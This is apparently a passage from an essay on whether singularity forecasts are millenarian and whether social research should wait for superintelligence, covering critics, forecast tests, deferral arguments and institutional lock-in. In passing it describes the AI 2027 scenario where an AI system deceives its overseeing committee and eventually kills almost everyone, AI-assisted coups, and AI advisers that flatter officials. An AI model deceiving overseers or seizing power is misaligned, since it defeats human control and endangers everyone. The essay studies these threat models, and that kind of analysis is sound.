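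Of the marks of millenarianism, the miraculous fits Singularitarians worst, since they expect people to build the machines. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, replies that the millennial impulse doesn't need the supernatural. Revolutionary socialists and fascists made similar promises, with science in place of prophecy, the *Volk* in place of the body of believers, and the state in place of the Kingdom of Heaven. On this view, a superintelligence could play the part of a god without being supernatural. Whether it does depends on how a believer explains its powers. It is much more like a god if the believer assumes it can do anything because it is very intelligent than if they can say how it would come to design better batteries, for example, and who would build them.

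Later scholars have widened Cohn's definition. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), from a research centre on apocalyptic movements, describes how Catherine Wessinger extended it to include heavenly salvation and secular groups, such as those that expect help from aliens. She distinguishes catastrophic millennialists, who expect the present order to collapse before a better one replaces it, from progressive ones, who work to bring the better order about. Her third group, avertive millennialists, think people can escape a great catastrophe by responding correctly. Much of the AI safety movement would fit that description, but an official who urges a government to prepare for a pandemic would nearly fit it too. Widening the definition therefore makes it less useful for judging whether a belief is reasonable.

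CenSAMM notes that liberal writers have also used the language of millenarianism to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics.

### Habits of mind

James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, writes about techno-millennialism as a sympathetic insider. In his history, hopes for better bodies and for a better society have always gone together. A Buddhist prophecy promises a kingdom without war or want whose people live for 80,000 years. In *New Atlantis* (1626), Francis Bacon based both hopes on science, imagining scientists who would prolong life and restore youth in a country without poverty. Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and William Godwin thought that reason would end oppression and, eventually, death. Hughes calls the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect". He thinks they gained ground when mainstream transhumanists stopped talking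 about an imminent break with history in order to join ordinary academic debates.

Hughes argues that hopes like those of the Singularitarians bring biases that lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to take the wrong attitude to reducing them. He doesn't conclude that the Singularitarians are wrong. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) summarizes the biases as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Fatalists think that nothing people do will change the outcome, and messianists think that only their own small group can save the world.

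These last two biases need opposite corrections. A fatalist needs to hear that his actions matter, but a messianist already believes this too strongly about himself. Both neglect voters and trade unions, the fatalist because he thinks they can't affect what is coming, and the messianist because he thinks only his own laboratory or institute counts. Hughes hopes that people who know about such biases can separate a grounded assessment of a risk from its "psycho-cultural baggage".

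In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers divide the world sharply in two, describe people as alienated within it, and promise a new world where people will have purified bodies. The alienation came largely from political oppression for the ancient writers, while for the modern ones it comes from having a body that forgets, falls ill and dies. Geraci also argued that such promises help to win money and prestige for research in robotics and AI. That is a reason to check the promises carefully, but it doesn't make them false, since medical researchers also raise money by promising cures and some of them succeed.

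Several commentators on Vinge in 1998 noticed the resemblance to millenarian belief. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill instead of prayer or self-discipline. His other examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. He wrote that such hopes often came with a kind of contempt for contemporary society and a belief that salvation lay outside it.

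Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save us. This may be a good reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more probable.

The same resemblance led More to a better conclusion. He thought the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes, and concluded that such an attractive idea needed critical examination. That examination led him to argue for a surge instead of a singularity.

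Sandberg worried about the effect on discussion. Of his three versions of the singularity, he considered the Transcension the most dangerous because it is the most overwhelming. People easily mistake it for destiny, and many feel helpless before something that seems all-powerful and inevitable. They then let "we cannot predict" end the inquiry, as believers do with "the Will of God". He objected to ending the inquiry, not to admitting ignorance. A meteorologist who can't tell you whether it will rain in three weeks can still explain why not and describe the usual weather for that time of year.

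### The society that futurists leave out

Other critics care less about whether these visions resemble religion than about what they omit. Cascio, whose description of politics Treder borrowed, made this complaint in an essay in 33rd Square's *Open the Future* (2012). Between 2001 and 2003 he had worked on a science-fiction game whose world included nanotechnology, AI, 3D printers, augmented reality, life extension and space colonies. He found that ten years later futurists were still offering much the same list, and that very few had come close to imagining the Arab Spring, the growth of inequality, the speed of urbanisation or the failure of world leaders to respond to global warming.

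Cascio gives several reasons. Technologies are easy to describe and obey well-understood physical laws, and companies will pay to hear about them. Political forecasts anger clients and expose the forecaster's own opinions. He also thinks that futurism, like older historical scholarship, has mostly been the work of men interested in the tools of power. His own list shows how hard political forecasting is. It includes "the death spiral of the European Union", but the union has survived, although Britain has since left. Cascio would say that he wasn't asking for predictions. He wants futurists to explain why something could happen, which is closer to social analysis.

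The journalist Annalee Newitz, in io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*, recalls a believer who claimed that potato chips would taste sublime after the singularity. Newitz objects that he had only imagined a more intense version of a present pleasure, not how technology might change a society. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance, leaving doctors with infections that nobody had planned for. Newitz goes too far in saying that the drug left us "just as vulnerable to disease", since people now survive many infections that would once have killed them. The stronger point is that a powerful invention gives people different problems and different wishes. Anyone who describes a future in which today's problems are gone and no new ones have appeared has probably not considered how people would live in it.

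Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, accuses Singularitarians and their allies of "superlative" futurism, which inflates ordinary political questions until the politics disappears. Worries about network security and usable software become plans for superintelligence, concern about access to healthcare becomes a quest for immortality, and concern about poverty becomes a promise of superabundance. Carrico matches these results with God's omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness, respectively. He also denies that there is a single thing called "technology" that could accelerate. Some techniques advance while others stall, and all of them depend on people who fund, test and regulate them and fight over who benefits. He argues that calling the whole process inevitable hides those struggles, usually to the advantage of whoever is winning them.

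This is a good account of how a forecast can distract people. Someone who expects machines to cure ageing by 2045 may well lose interest in who can afford insulin today. But the effect of that hope on health policy has no bearing on whether a cure is possible. To judge whether the forecasts are true, Carrico relies largely on earlier disappointments, such as nuclear energy too cheap to meter and the paperless office. He also wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would. More computing power has since improved AI much more than that comparison suggests.

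### What a resemblance can prove

Broderick answered Doctorow in the comments under his column. He wrote that he had heard the joke about the rapture before and had dealt with it in a book ten years earlier. He described the singularity as a metaphor from science, taken from the upward curve of an exponential graph, and said everything else was guesswork mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads". He quoted Vinge, who in 1986 had called it an ironic accident of the calendar that religious interest in such events coincided with objective evidence for one. Broderick thus concedes what Hughes says about hope and dread, but insists that the argument for the singularity must be judged separately.

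Suppose a preacher and a virologist both predict a plague next winter. The preacher has counted the years in the Book of Daniel, and the virologist has watched a virus spread among poultry workers. The preacher's reasons don't make the virologist's any worse.

The long record of failed prophecies is useful evidence, but weaker than critics often suppose. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, and groups the warnings of AI "doomers" with them. The list is a good reason not to trust people merely because they are confident. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction. Failed predictions of paradise can't be excused this way, because people would have been around to record a success. Most of the claims on the list also came from religious traditions, and a mistaken reading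 of scripture isn't evidence about what computers can do.

Some transformations have been sudden and close to total. Early in 1519, anyone in the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan who predicted that strangers with unknown weapons would destroy the city within three years would have sounded like a prophet of doom. The city fell in August 1521. The prediction would have had most of Cohn's features, except salvation, and it would have been correct. Social conditions still mattered, despite the suddenness. The Spaniards won with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule, so someone who understood those resentments would have understood a good deal about the danger.

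Alexander's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, on Slate Star Codex, objects that critics classify futurists instead of asking what will happen. He is responding to a *Boston Review* essay that sorted futurists by whether they were optimists and whether they believed in a singularity. According to Alexander, the essay then judged each group by its members' sex, race and wealth, and never argued about whether a singularity would come. His objection also applies to people who say "rapture of the nerds" and offer no further argument. It doesn't apply to Hughes, who uses the religious comparison to find likely errors and doesn't claim that it settles anything.

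Alexander's example of bad futurism is Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who published a novel in 1733 about letters from the end of the twentieth century. Madden's 1990s have no new technology and much the same politics as his own day, and his letter-writers mainly condemn Catholics. He made the opposite mistake to the millenarians by expecting too little change. A critic at the time who dismissed every forecast of radical change as disguised religion would have rejected an accurate description of the industrial revolution in favor of Madden's novel.

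### Six tests

A better approach is to look at how people support a forecast and which possibilities they allow for. The critics and the people they criticise suggest six questions. Some come from a list that Hughes found on Wikipedia, in which somebody, presumably a Singularitarian, explained how the singularity differs from the Rapture. The differences included the evidence for the singularity, its uncertain outcome, and the fact that people would cause it and could influence it.

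- Does the author state a mechanism that takes us from here to there, or rely on a power that needs no explanation?
- Does the author name signs that would count against the forecast? Sandberg's complaint was about people who had stopped looking for any.
- Can evidence change the date? CenSAMM lists the interpretation of disappointed expectations among the recurring features of millenarian movements, so it isn't enough to choose a new date when the old one passes. The evidence must be of a kind that could have moved the date either way.
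- Are there intermediate stages, which people living through them could recognise?
- Is the outcome mixed, with the losses and new problems that Newitz expects?
- Can people's choices alter what happens, as Hughes's fatalist denies?

The questions about mechanism and willingness to revise matter more than the others. An astronomer who calculates that a large asteroid will hit the earth in three years may describe no intermediate stages and no mixed outcome, and there may be nothing anyone can do. She is still not a millenarian, because she has a mechanism and will change her mind if new observations show a different orbit. Someone who has no mechanism and won't revise is much more open to the charge of millenarianism, however moderate the forecast. All these questions test how people reason, so a forecast that passes every one can still be false.

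The table applies the tests to four well-known texts: Vinge's 1993 essay, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Yudkowsky's youthful essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), and *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025.

| Test | Vinge | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes, but incomplete | Yes |
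| Signs against it | Yes | Weak | Weak | Yes |
| Date open to evidence | Partly | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| Intermediate stages | Before the event | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Mixed outcomes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Human choice | Partly | Partly | Mainly to hasten it | Yes |

Vinge's forecast is easier to test than his "opaque wall" suggests. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge named specific years that couldn't keep being pushed back. He also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate its design. Even a clear sign like this needs interpretation, because processor clock speeds leveled off in about 2004 but chipmakers found other ways to increase performance.

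Vernor Vinge wrote that the physical extinction of the human race was possible, and he found even the good outcomes unsettling. He is weakest on human choice. He thought no ban would work, because if one country gave up the advantages of automation, somebody else would get them first. But he was not a complete fatalist, since he left politics a small role. He wrote that people could still set the initial conditions, and that some ways of starting were less dangerous than others.

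Kurzweil seems aware of how he comes across. Hughes mentions that *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of its author as a street prophet of the End Times. The book sets out far more stages than the other older texts, with forecasts for particular decades on the way to a singularity in 2045, and it has a long chapter on dangers such as engineered viruses and hostile AI. Its main weakness is that so little could count against it. If one technology stops improving, Kurzweil expects another to take over, so he learns nothing from the end of any particular trend. His curves also hardly change during two world wars and the Great Depression, which he takes to show that progress doesn't depend much on events. He does, however, want governments to fund defences against the dangers he describes. He kept the date of 2045 in a sequel published in 2024. That isn't a fault in itself, since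 the date has not passed, but it is hard to say what he could have observed in the nineteen years between the books that would have made him change it.

Yudkowsky's essay has the clearest arithmetic of the four. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because engineers do two years of work, and that AI systems as capable as people take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one, then in six months, then in three. The doublings add up to

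2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky estimated that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in 2021, and that the process could begin then. The formula gives an infinite speed four years after the process begins.

Readers can check every step of this mechanism, so they can easily find what it leaves out. The formula includes only the time that designers spend thinking. If each new generation of chips also takes a month to make, no doubling can take less than a month, and the doublings no longer converge on a final date.

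The rest of the essay is much closer to what Cohn described. Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote it, and he was furious about disease, hunger, dictatorship and old age, all of which he expected greater minds to end. He thought that no problem is hard in itself, only hard for minds at a certain level, so a large enough increase in intelligence would make every solution obvious. A mind like that would have something very like a god's omniscience, so he didn't have to explain how it would persuade a dictator to leave. He hoped people would choose to bring this about sooner, but he left them little to decide afterwards. He has since filed the essay among his obsolete writings and become one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Prophets who reinterpret a failed date usually go on promising the same future, whereas Yudkowsky gave up the promise but kept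 much of his reasoning about greater minds.

*AI 2027* gave the nearest date when it appeared, under three years away, and it does best on the tests. It follows a fictional American company, month by month, as it builds AI systems that speed up its own research, until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Meanwhile, junior programmers lose work, protesters march in Washington, and China steals a model. The story then splits on whether a small committee keeps using the company's most advanced system despite evidence that the system is deceiving the committee. If the committee keeps using it, AI eventually kills almost everybody. If the committee slows down, people keep control and become very rich, but a handful of them hold enormous power.

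*AI 2027* describes a transformation that is earthly, collective, imminent and close to total, but it also gives a mechanism, describes stages and makes the ending depend on what people decide. It includes testable numbers too. It forecast that coding systems would score 85 percent on a standard test of fixing software by the middle of 2025, and the best scored about 75 percent that summer. A self-assessment in February 2026 reported that the measurable quantities in its predictions for 2025 had moved at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's speed. At that speed, an event forecast for December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and happen in the spring of 2029. Kokotajlo had already said in late 2025 that he now thought in terms of "around 2030", with a great deal of uncertainty.

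An open-minded forecaster should behave this way, but that doesn't make the forecast right. The authors graded their own work. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but AI research accelerates in the scenario, so a slow first year might be followed by a fast third one, or the acceleration might never come. Both endings are extreme, and neither describes a world in which AI turns out to be merely useful and troublesome.

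The grade of 65 percent mostly reflects technical and commercial measures and is no guide to how the committee would vote. A forecaster could better predict the vote by studying how company boards and governments have treated engineers who warned them about an unsafe reactor or aircraft.

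## Should social questions wait for superintelligence?

A sociologist might need four years to study how company boards treat worried engineers. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years could tell her not to start, arguing that by the time she finished, a machine would either be able to read all existing board minutes and answer her question in an afternoon, or have killed everyone, leaving nobody to use the answer.

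This is the deferral argument. At its strongest, it has five steps:

1. People will probably build a superintelligence soon.
2. If that goes badly, people will die or lose control of their future, and nothing we have learned about schools or wages will help them.
3. If it goes well, the machine will answer social questions far better than we can, or create so much abundance that most of them stop mattering.
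4. Which of these happens depends on whether the builders make the machine safe.
5. People who care about society should therefore work on safe superintelligence and leave everything else until later.

Waiting is good advice for some questions. Suppose an archivist wants to index a county's parish registers, which would take her ten years by hand. If software that can do it in a week will arrive in three years, she will finish almost seven years earlier by waiting, and can do something else in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept the same reasoning about medicine. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than people do, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives.

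Bostrom generalised the point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter, he treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer is worth little, and our successors will probably be better equipped to find it. He quotes a colleague as saying that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. But Bostrom wanted people to postpone only the timeless questions. His list of urgent work includes social questions, such as how to shape the culture of the AI risk field and whether its members can absorb an idea that overturns their plans.

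### Who wants to wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people who expect superintelligence commonly think everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to this view, if we fail, we lose power permanently, and if we succeed, we use AI to solve our other problems. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used to describe its plan similarly, as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. But that was a plan for a company, and he didn't conclude that social scientists should stop working.

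The young Yudkowsky (2000) came closer to the full argument in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He wrote that he liked to think of himself as "solving, quite literally, all the problems of the world". He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible", though he no longer favors such haste.

The best-known recent example is Elon Musk's advice about retirement. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a podcast audience in January not to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years because "it won't matter" once AI and robots end scarcity. The economist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) that AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. Musk's advice is also risky even if he is probably right, because saving unnecessarily means going without some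 holidays, while failing to save could mean being poor at seventy.

Abundance would also leave open the question of who gets what. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion could give each person thousands of AI and robot assistants, but warn that the gains might go to a few people, or that established interests might get governments to limit those gains. People who expect abundance therefore still have a reason to study property, taxation and lobbying.

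A Singularitarian need not favor waiting. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by a writer whose business card describes him as a "singularitarian". In Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, he argues that people must work out principles for steering the technology without delay, because machines with general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030, even if a later date is more likely. He shares the deferral argument's premise that there may be little time left, but concludes from it that social questions are urgent.

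### Steering requires foresight

Bostrom objected in 1998 that if we knew nothing about the world after a singularity, we would have no reason to steer towards a good one. This objection applies to anyone who argues both that social questions should wait for superintelligence and that the world after it is unpredictable.

The deferral argument concludes that people should work on safety. For the sake of the later world, that work is worth doing only if it raises the chance of a good outcome. The claim that it does is a conditional forecast about life after the singularity. Someone who thinks such forecasts are impossible therefore has no basis for the claim, and no reason to expect safety work to help the later world more than any other activity would.

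In 2000, Yudkowsky thought that Singularitarians with very different expectations should divide their efforts in about the same way. He missed that their expectations affect whether they have a reason to hurry. One of his imagined believers expects rapid economic growth to end poverty, and another expects everyone to become a god. A third sees no point in predicting what lies beyond the singularity, since a dog, a Neanderthal and a nineteenth-century human would all have failed. Unlike the first two, he has no reason to hurry unless he secretly expects life after the singularity to be better.

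Yudkowsky's case for speed also relied on social forecasts. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, planet-wide war, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. He opposed bans because he thought they would push research towards rogue states or terrorists. These are claims about how governments behave when they feel threatened, and political scientists could have tested them against the history of chemical and nuclear weapons.

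Someone can defend deferral without claiming total ignorance about the future. They might expect an aligned superintelligence to improve society without being able to describe the improvements, just as parents can know that a good doctor will help their child without knowing what the diagnosis will be. This position is consistent and needs an answer, but it still relies on some social knowledge. A doctor helps only if the parents call her in time, tell her the truth and follow her advice, and she may be working for someone who doesn't want the child to recover.

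Some critics object more to the passivity of waiting than to the logic behind it. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, argues that nobody can be certain the future is beyond our control, and that since beliefs affect behaviour, it may be essential in practice to believe we can make a difference. Cascio told Danaylov (2012), in *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity*, that the lack of human agency was one of the things that upset him most about the idea of a singularity. Cannon's argument is a good reason to act as if choices matter, but it isn't evidence that they do, which would require identifying specific choices that make a difference.

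### Which decisions come before the machine?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what that would be like, they imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if the US government had been forced to decide within a day, it would have chosen a much riskier course.

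If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But people cannot think ten times faster, and institutions keep many of their old delays. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology develops at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They then raise the deferral argument as an objection to their own paper, and answer it by sorting problems by when people have to decide. Preparing for nanotechnology and for technologies that reshape what people want can mostly wait, they argue, because both will probably come late, although they would like a few people to develop expertise now. They give three kinds of reason why other problems can't wait.

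Some social problems can arise before there is a superintelligence to help solve them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company and make their control permanent. Asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power would then be useless, because that group would own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since an AI-driven coup would be easier with powerful people helping. AI may also become good at persuasion before anyone can use it to govern persuasive AI.

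In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and they will probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the last significant one on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Politicians and chief executives also usually stay in office for years, so voters and boards may choose the people in charge during an intelligence explosion before it begins.

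Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rival powers have an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner takes everything. They could instead agree to divide the world's resources 80 to 20. Both might accept if each extra slice is worth less to them than the one before, as it is when the value of a share is the square root of its size.

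| | Value of racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.8 | √0.8, or about 0.89 |
| Underdog | 0.2 | √0.2, or about 0.45 |

Both sides do better by agreeing before they know who will win. Once the favourite has won, sharing is worth 0.89 to it and keeping everything is worth 1, so it has no reason to share. No superintelligence can recover this bargain afterwards, however wise its advice, because the bargain was attractive only while the outcome was unknown. The same applies inside a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who begin to see themselves as part of such a group will lose their enthusiasm for the rule.

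Finally, people can influence when a superintelligence starts to help, who may consult it and what its advice is like. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't use the best publicly available models, and changing the rules takes time. An AI adviser might flatter a minister or make her question her assumptions, depending on norms that companies are writing now, and she might ignore its advice. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. This is a serious problem for the idea that superintelligence will solve social problems simply by having the answers.

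MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. The researchers would have to do this soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI automates their work. The same limit applies to Jedlička's strikers and rebels, who can exert pressure only while somebody still depends on them.

Evidence can disappear as well as opportunities. Between 1936 and 1938, the US government paid out-of-work writers to interview people born into slavery, and they collected more than two thousand accounts. Thirty years later, even a cleverer interviewer would have found almost none of these people alive. If attitudes and family life are about to change enormously, no later machine will be able to go back and ask people in 2026 what they thought. Anyone who wants to leave social questions to a superintelligence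 therefore has a reason to collect good records for it now.

### Objections to preparing early

MacAskill and Moorhouse report an objection from AI safety advocates, who argue that the technical problem of giving an AI goals reliably should come first, because deciding what those goals should be is no use until somebody can do that. They accept that the choice of goals depends on solving the technical problem, but reply that solving it is not enough. An engineer who can make an AI obey still has to decide what it should do if a president gives it an order that may break the constitution.

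A pessimist could say that if superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone, plans for sharing out the solar system help only in the unlikely case that it doesn't. This is a fair reason to give space law low priority, but not to ignore politics. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Whether states would sign and keep such a treaty is a question for social analysis, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, everyone's life depends on the answer.

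Thorstad doubts that acceleration will be sustained. If he is right, preparing is much less urgent, and people who spent the 2020s drafting rules for digital minds will have neglected more immediate problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that we should prepare despite uncertainty, which is reasonable as long as the preparation takes little effort or is useful anyway. Teaching civil servants to use AI meets that standard better than drafting property law for distant stars.

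The most damaging objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals is that they depend on social forecasts. The bargain between the two powers works only if the winner keeps its word when nobody can punish it. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 and broke it by invading 22 months later. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope AI will help. They also want "responsible" people to hold power during the intelligence explosion, but rivals will disagree about who those people are. And they concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century's challenges would have missed many of them. Since a lasting bad rule is worse than no rule, this is a reason to favour preparations that are easy to reverse.

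### How long could early arrangements last?

If the institutions people set up around the time of a singularity could last for millions of years, choosing them would matter more than almost any other social decision. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky relied partly on this idea, called lock-in, to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In a later post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says it rests on no thorough technical report, although he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

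In 2022 Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman expanded those notes into a long report on what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Their argument has four main steps.

The first concerns storage. People can keep digital information intact by making several copies, comparing them and correcting any that differ. Suppose each copy of a sentence has a one in a thousand chance of becoming corrupt in a year. With three copies and an annual majority vote, the sentence is lost only if at least two become corrupt in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of losing the sentence is about one in a hundred million.

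Storing a text perfectly isn't enough to preserve its values, because readers disagree about what it means. Chinese governments examined would-be officials on Confucian texts until 1905, some two thousand years after the Han emperors adopted them, but scholars had reinterpreted those texts many times. The second step is therefore to preserve the values in much greater detail than a written constitution allows. An institution could store whole minds that understand what its founders wanted, and consult them, unchanged, whenever a new case arises.

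Third, somebody has to carry out the instructions. Human institutions drift partly because officials die and their successors have different ideas. AGI systems could replace the officials, with copies checking one another against the original and replacing any that had changed.

The fourth step is defence. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, nobody on Earth could overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could then pursue its aims for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

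They claim that this will become feasible, not that it is likely. It requires AGI that reliably does what its designers intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It also requires the powers to agree, or one of them to defeat the rest. The resulting regime would then have to be extraordinarily stable. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk can be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

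Hanson's reply to Shulman about superorganisms also applies here. A group that keeps returning to an old saved copy learns less, and an institution that cannot learn may fail when it meets something new. Its designers could let it change its methods but not its values. It would then need to tell the two apart, and people have rarely agreed on how to do that. Private property, for example, could be seen as a value or as a method of making people prosperous. A dominant institution with no rivals might survive being slow to learn, but an asteroid or a design flaw could still destroy it. The founders might also choose not to bind everyone who comes after them, but that would prevent lock-in only if everyone with enough power to impose it made the same choice.

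Lock-in would nearly reverse the picture of the opaque wall, because forecasters would face the most uncertainty before and during the founding of a lasting institution, and less afterwards. If a secure institution banned copying a mind without its consent, people could predict that the ban would still be in force ten thousand years later, though they couldn't predict the music of the time. Today's forecasters can't make that prediction because they don't know which rules will be locked in. But they can study who is likely to take part in the founding and which clauses in past founding documents have been hard to undo. For example, the United States constitution of 1787 gave every state equal votes in the Senate, and no state can lose them without its consent.

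It would be sensible to avoid permanent decisions until a superintelligence can advise us, and a supporter of deferral might call lock-in the best reason to wait. But people would have to prevent one another from making such decisions in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for example, an agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without widespread approval. Somebody has to negotiate it before the probes are ready.

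### What is the work worth if it may soon be useless?

A small calculation shows how strong the premises of futility have to be. Let p be the chance that a singularity makes ordinary social analysis useless. Let V be the value of that analysis if no such break comes, and W the value of analysing the transition if it does. The expected value is

(1 − p)V + pW

Set V at 100, in whatever units you like.

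| Value of analysing the transition (W) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 28 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 200 | 280 |

If W is 0, even a 90 percent chance of a break leaves a tenth of the original value. The total approaches zero only when p is near 1 and W is near 0. If W is larger than V, social analysis becomes more valuable as a singularity becomes more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to think W is large, since so many decisions come early, and lock-in would make it larger. W would be smaller in a takeoff lasting a few hundred hours, because few people could use an analysis made during it, though people could still use one made beforehand. Vinge thought speculation was most valuable when the transition was slow.

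The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a good deal, including timing. If a study of school meals would be useful for thirty years and the break comes in ten, children will still have benefited for ten years. If a third of V arrives before the break in this way, the total rises from 10 to 40 when p is 0.9 and W is 0. The formula also treats W as positive, although a confident but mistaken analysis could lead a government into a bad treaty. Finally, it holds p fixed, but people who understand how AI companies and governments behave might be able to delay the break or make it less severe.

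The most important omission is the value of other work she could do. Suppose our sociologist could produce 40 units of value by joining an AI safety team. If p is 0.5 and W is 20, her current work is worth 60, so she should stay. If p is 0.9 and W is still 20, it is worth only 28, and she should move. So the deferral argument can justify changing jobs even when social analysis is far from pointless. The argument is most defensible in this form, as a claim about priorities, and the futility thesis is a much stronger claim.

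The answer also depends on how many people have already moved to safety research. One member of the reading group on Bostrom's book agreed that urgent problems should come first, but expected safety research to reach diminishing returns quickly and thought other work, such as research on neglected diseases, deserved more effort too. The hundredth person on a safety team will usually add less than the tenth, while the first person to study how AI laboratories make decisions under pressure may add a lot. People also have different skills. A sociologist who can get frightened employees to talk might contribute much less than 40 units as a programmer, and the safety team may need to know what those employees would tell her.
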